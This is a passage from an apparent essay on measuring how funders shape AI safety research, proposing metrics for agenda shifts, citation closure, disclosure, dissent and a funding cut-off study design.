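G is the share of grantees' papers that match the call, N is the share for the comparison group, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after. If grantees go from 20% to 50% while the comparison group goes from 20% to 35%, the agenda shift is 15 percentage points. Software can do most of the matching, but people who do not know how the papers were funded should check a sample. The comparison must start before the funder consulted anyone about the call, because researchers often help write it.

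Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of an AI model do, would be a good test of whether funders shape what is studied. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right about the cause, work on the subject should have grown faster among those grantmakers' grantees than among similar researchers elsewhere. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work. If grantees drop it when their grants end, that would also suggest that they adjust their research to suit funders.

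### Citation closure

Citation closure is the tendency of a group to cite itself. The share of a group's citations that go to its own members is a poor measure in a young field, so a fairer measure divides that share by the group's share of the relevant papers. If people in a donor's network wrote 30% of the relevant papers on a topic but receive 60% of the citations in one another's work, the ratio is 2. Most specialties would probably score above 1, so the ratio needs to be compared with that of a field of similar size and age.

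Missing citations may be more informative. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. An outsider could list 20 of these methods with the papers that introduced them, then check how often later papers using the same methods cite the originals. A low rate would support the complaint that the newcomers are insular, but it would implicate the funder only if grantees cited the originals less often than other researchers did.

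### Disclosure

The disclosure rate is the easiest of these measures to calculate, but naming a sponsor reveals little about what the sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covered 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Of these, 95 had industry funding, but only 20 of the 95 (21%) disclosed the sponsor's role. In one of the 20, the sponsor reportedly had no part in design or analysis. In the other 19, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the writing.

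A useful funding disclosure in AI safety would cover whether the funder suggested the question, saw a draft or could ask for changes, and whether any author evaluates grants for that funder. Forum posts should include the same information, since much of the field's research appears on forums.

### Dissent, and who pays for it

The share of funded studies that contradict the funder is the most direct measure of dissent, but the figure depends on what counts as a contradiction. Some disagreements threaten a funder's programme far more than others.

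| What a study disputes | Example of a finding | What the funder would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| A method | One interpretability technique does not work | A few grants |
| A priority | Public campaigning reduces risk more than technical research does | The balance of its spending |
| The premise | Advanced AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | The whole programme |

If grantees often dispute their funder's methods but never its premise, a single percentage for all disagreements would make them look more independent than they are. Someone would also need to record the funder's position on each question before the studies appear, because otherwise the funder could claim afterwards that it had agreed all along. No such count of disagreements seems to exist for existential-risk or AI safety research.

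Donors have funded dissent in some cases. A Transformer article criticises the "tight circle" of donors behind many training programmes and describes an "intellectual bubble" in which people may mistake groupthink for truth. The same article names Coefficient Giving as Transformer's primary funder. A funder that controlled its grantees closely would probably not have tolerated this criticism. But the article disputes only the field's methods and priorities. It accepts the premise that AI may be very dangerous and calls for the field to earn more trust. Grace's article on the counterarguments goes further and addresses the premise itself.

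Donors have also offered prizes for disagreement. In September 2022, two months before it collapsed, the FTX Future Fund announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its views on the future of AI. Such a prize is good evidence that a funder wants to hear objections to its premise. But it supports independence less than a salary does, because entrants must do the work first and may get nothing, and the funder usually chooses the judges or sets their instructions.

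### A study at the funding cut-off

Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off, as MATS could do with its fellows, could also identify a funder's influence on its grantees' work, if the funder agreed to the following steps:

1. The funder records its position on ten disputed questions before the round opens.
2. Evaluators score every application, and the funder pays for the highest scores until the money runs out.
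3. Readers who do not know who received money rate all the applicants' publications from the two years before the decision and the three years after it. They use a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the funder) to 100 (complete agreement).
4. An outside analyst compares the change in these ratings just above and just below the cut-off.

The grant is the likely cause of a difference between the two groups. Their scores were almost the same, so selection cannot explain it, and new discoveries reach both groups, so shared evidence cannot either. A grantee might flatter the funder, or she might spend three years among people who sincerely persuade her. An anonymous survey would help distinguish these. If her published opinions moved towards the funder's but her anonymous answers did not, she was probably trying to please the funder.

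The study would need about 140 applicants on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, if individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications, but few of them can have been close to its cut-off, so several rounds or funders would have to pool their data. If 40% of rejected applicants found money from a like-minded donor, the measured effect would shrink to 3 points, and the study would need nearly 400 applicants on each side.

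Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off would also miss the kind of fear Cremer described. People who have just been rejected often plan to apply again, so they have as much reason to be careful as those who succeeded. If both groups held back equally, they would look the same and the study would find no influence.

A second experiment could test, before anybody receives a grant, whether researchers avoid proposing projects that challenge a funder's premise. A funder would invite several hundred researchers to propose projects and tell a random half that a panel with no ties to the funder would make the decisions. The other half would apply to the funder's own staff as usual. If the first group proposed more such projects, researchers had been holding back. Coefficient Giving could try this with a small part of its budget, though it would have to let the panel fund some projects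 its own staff would have turned down.
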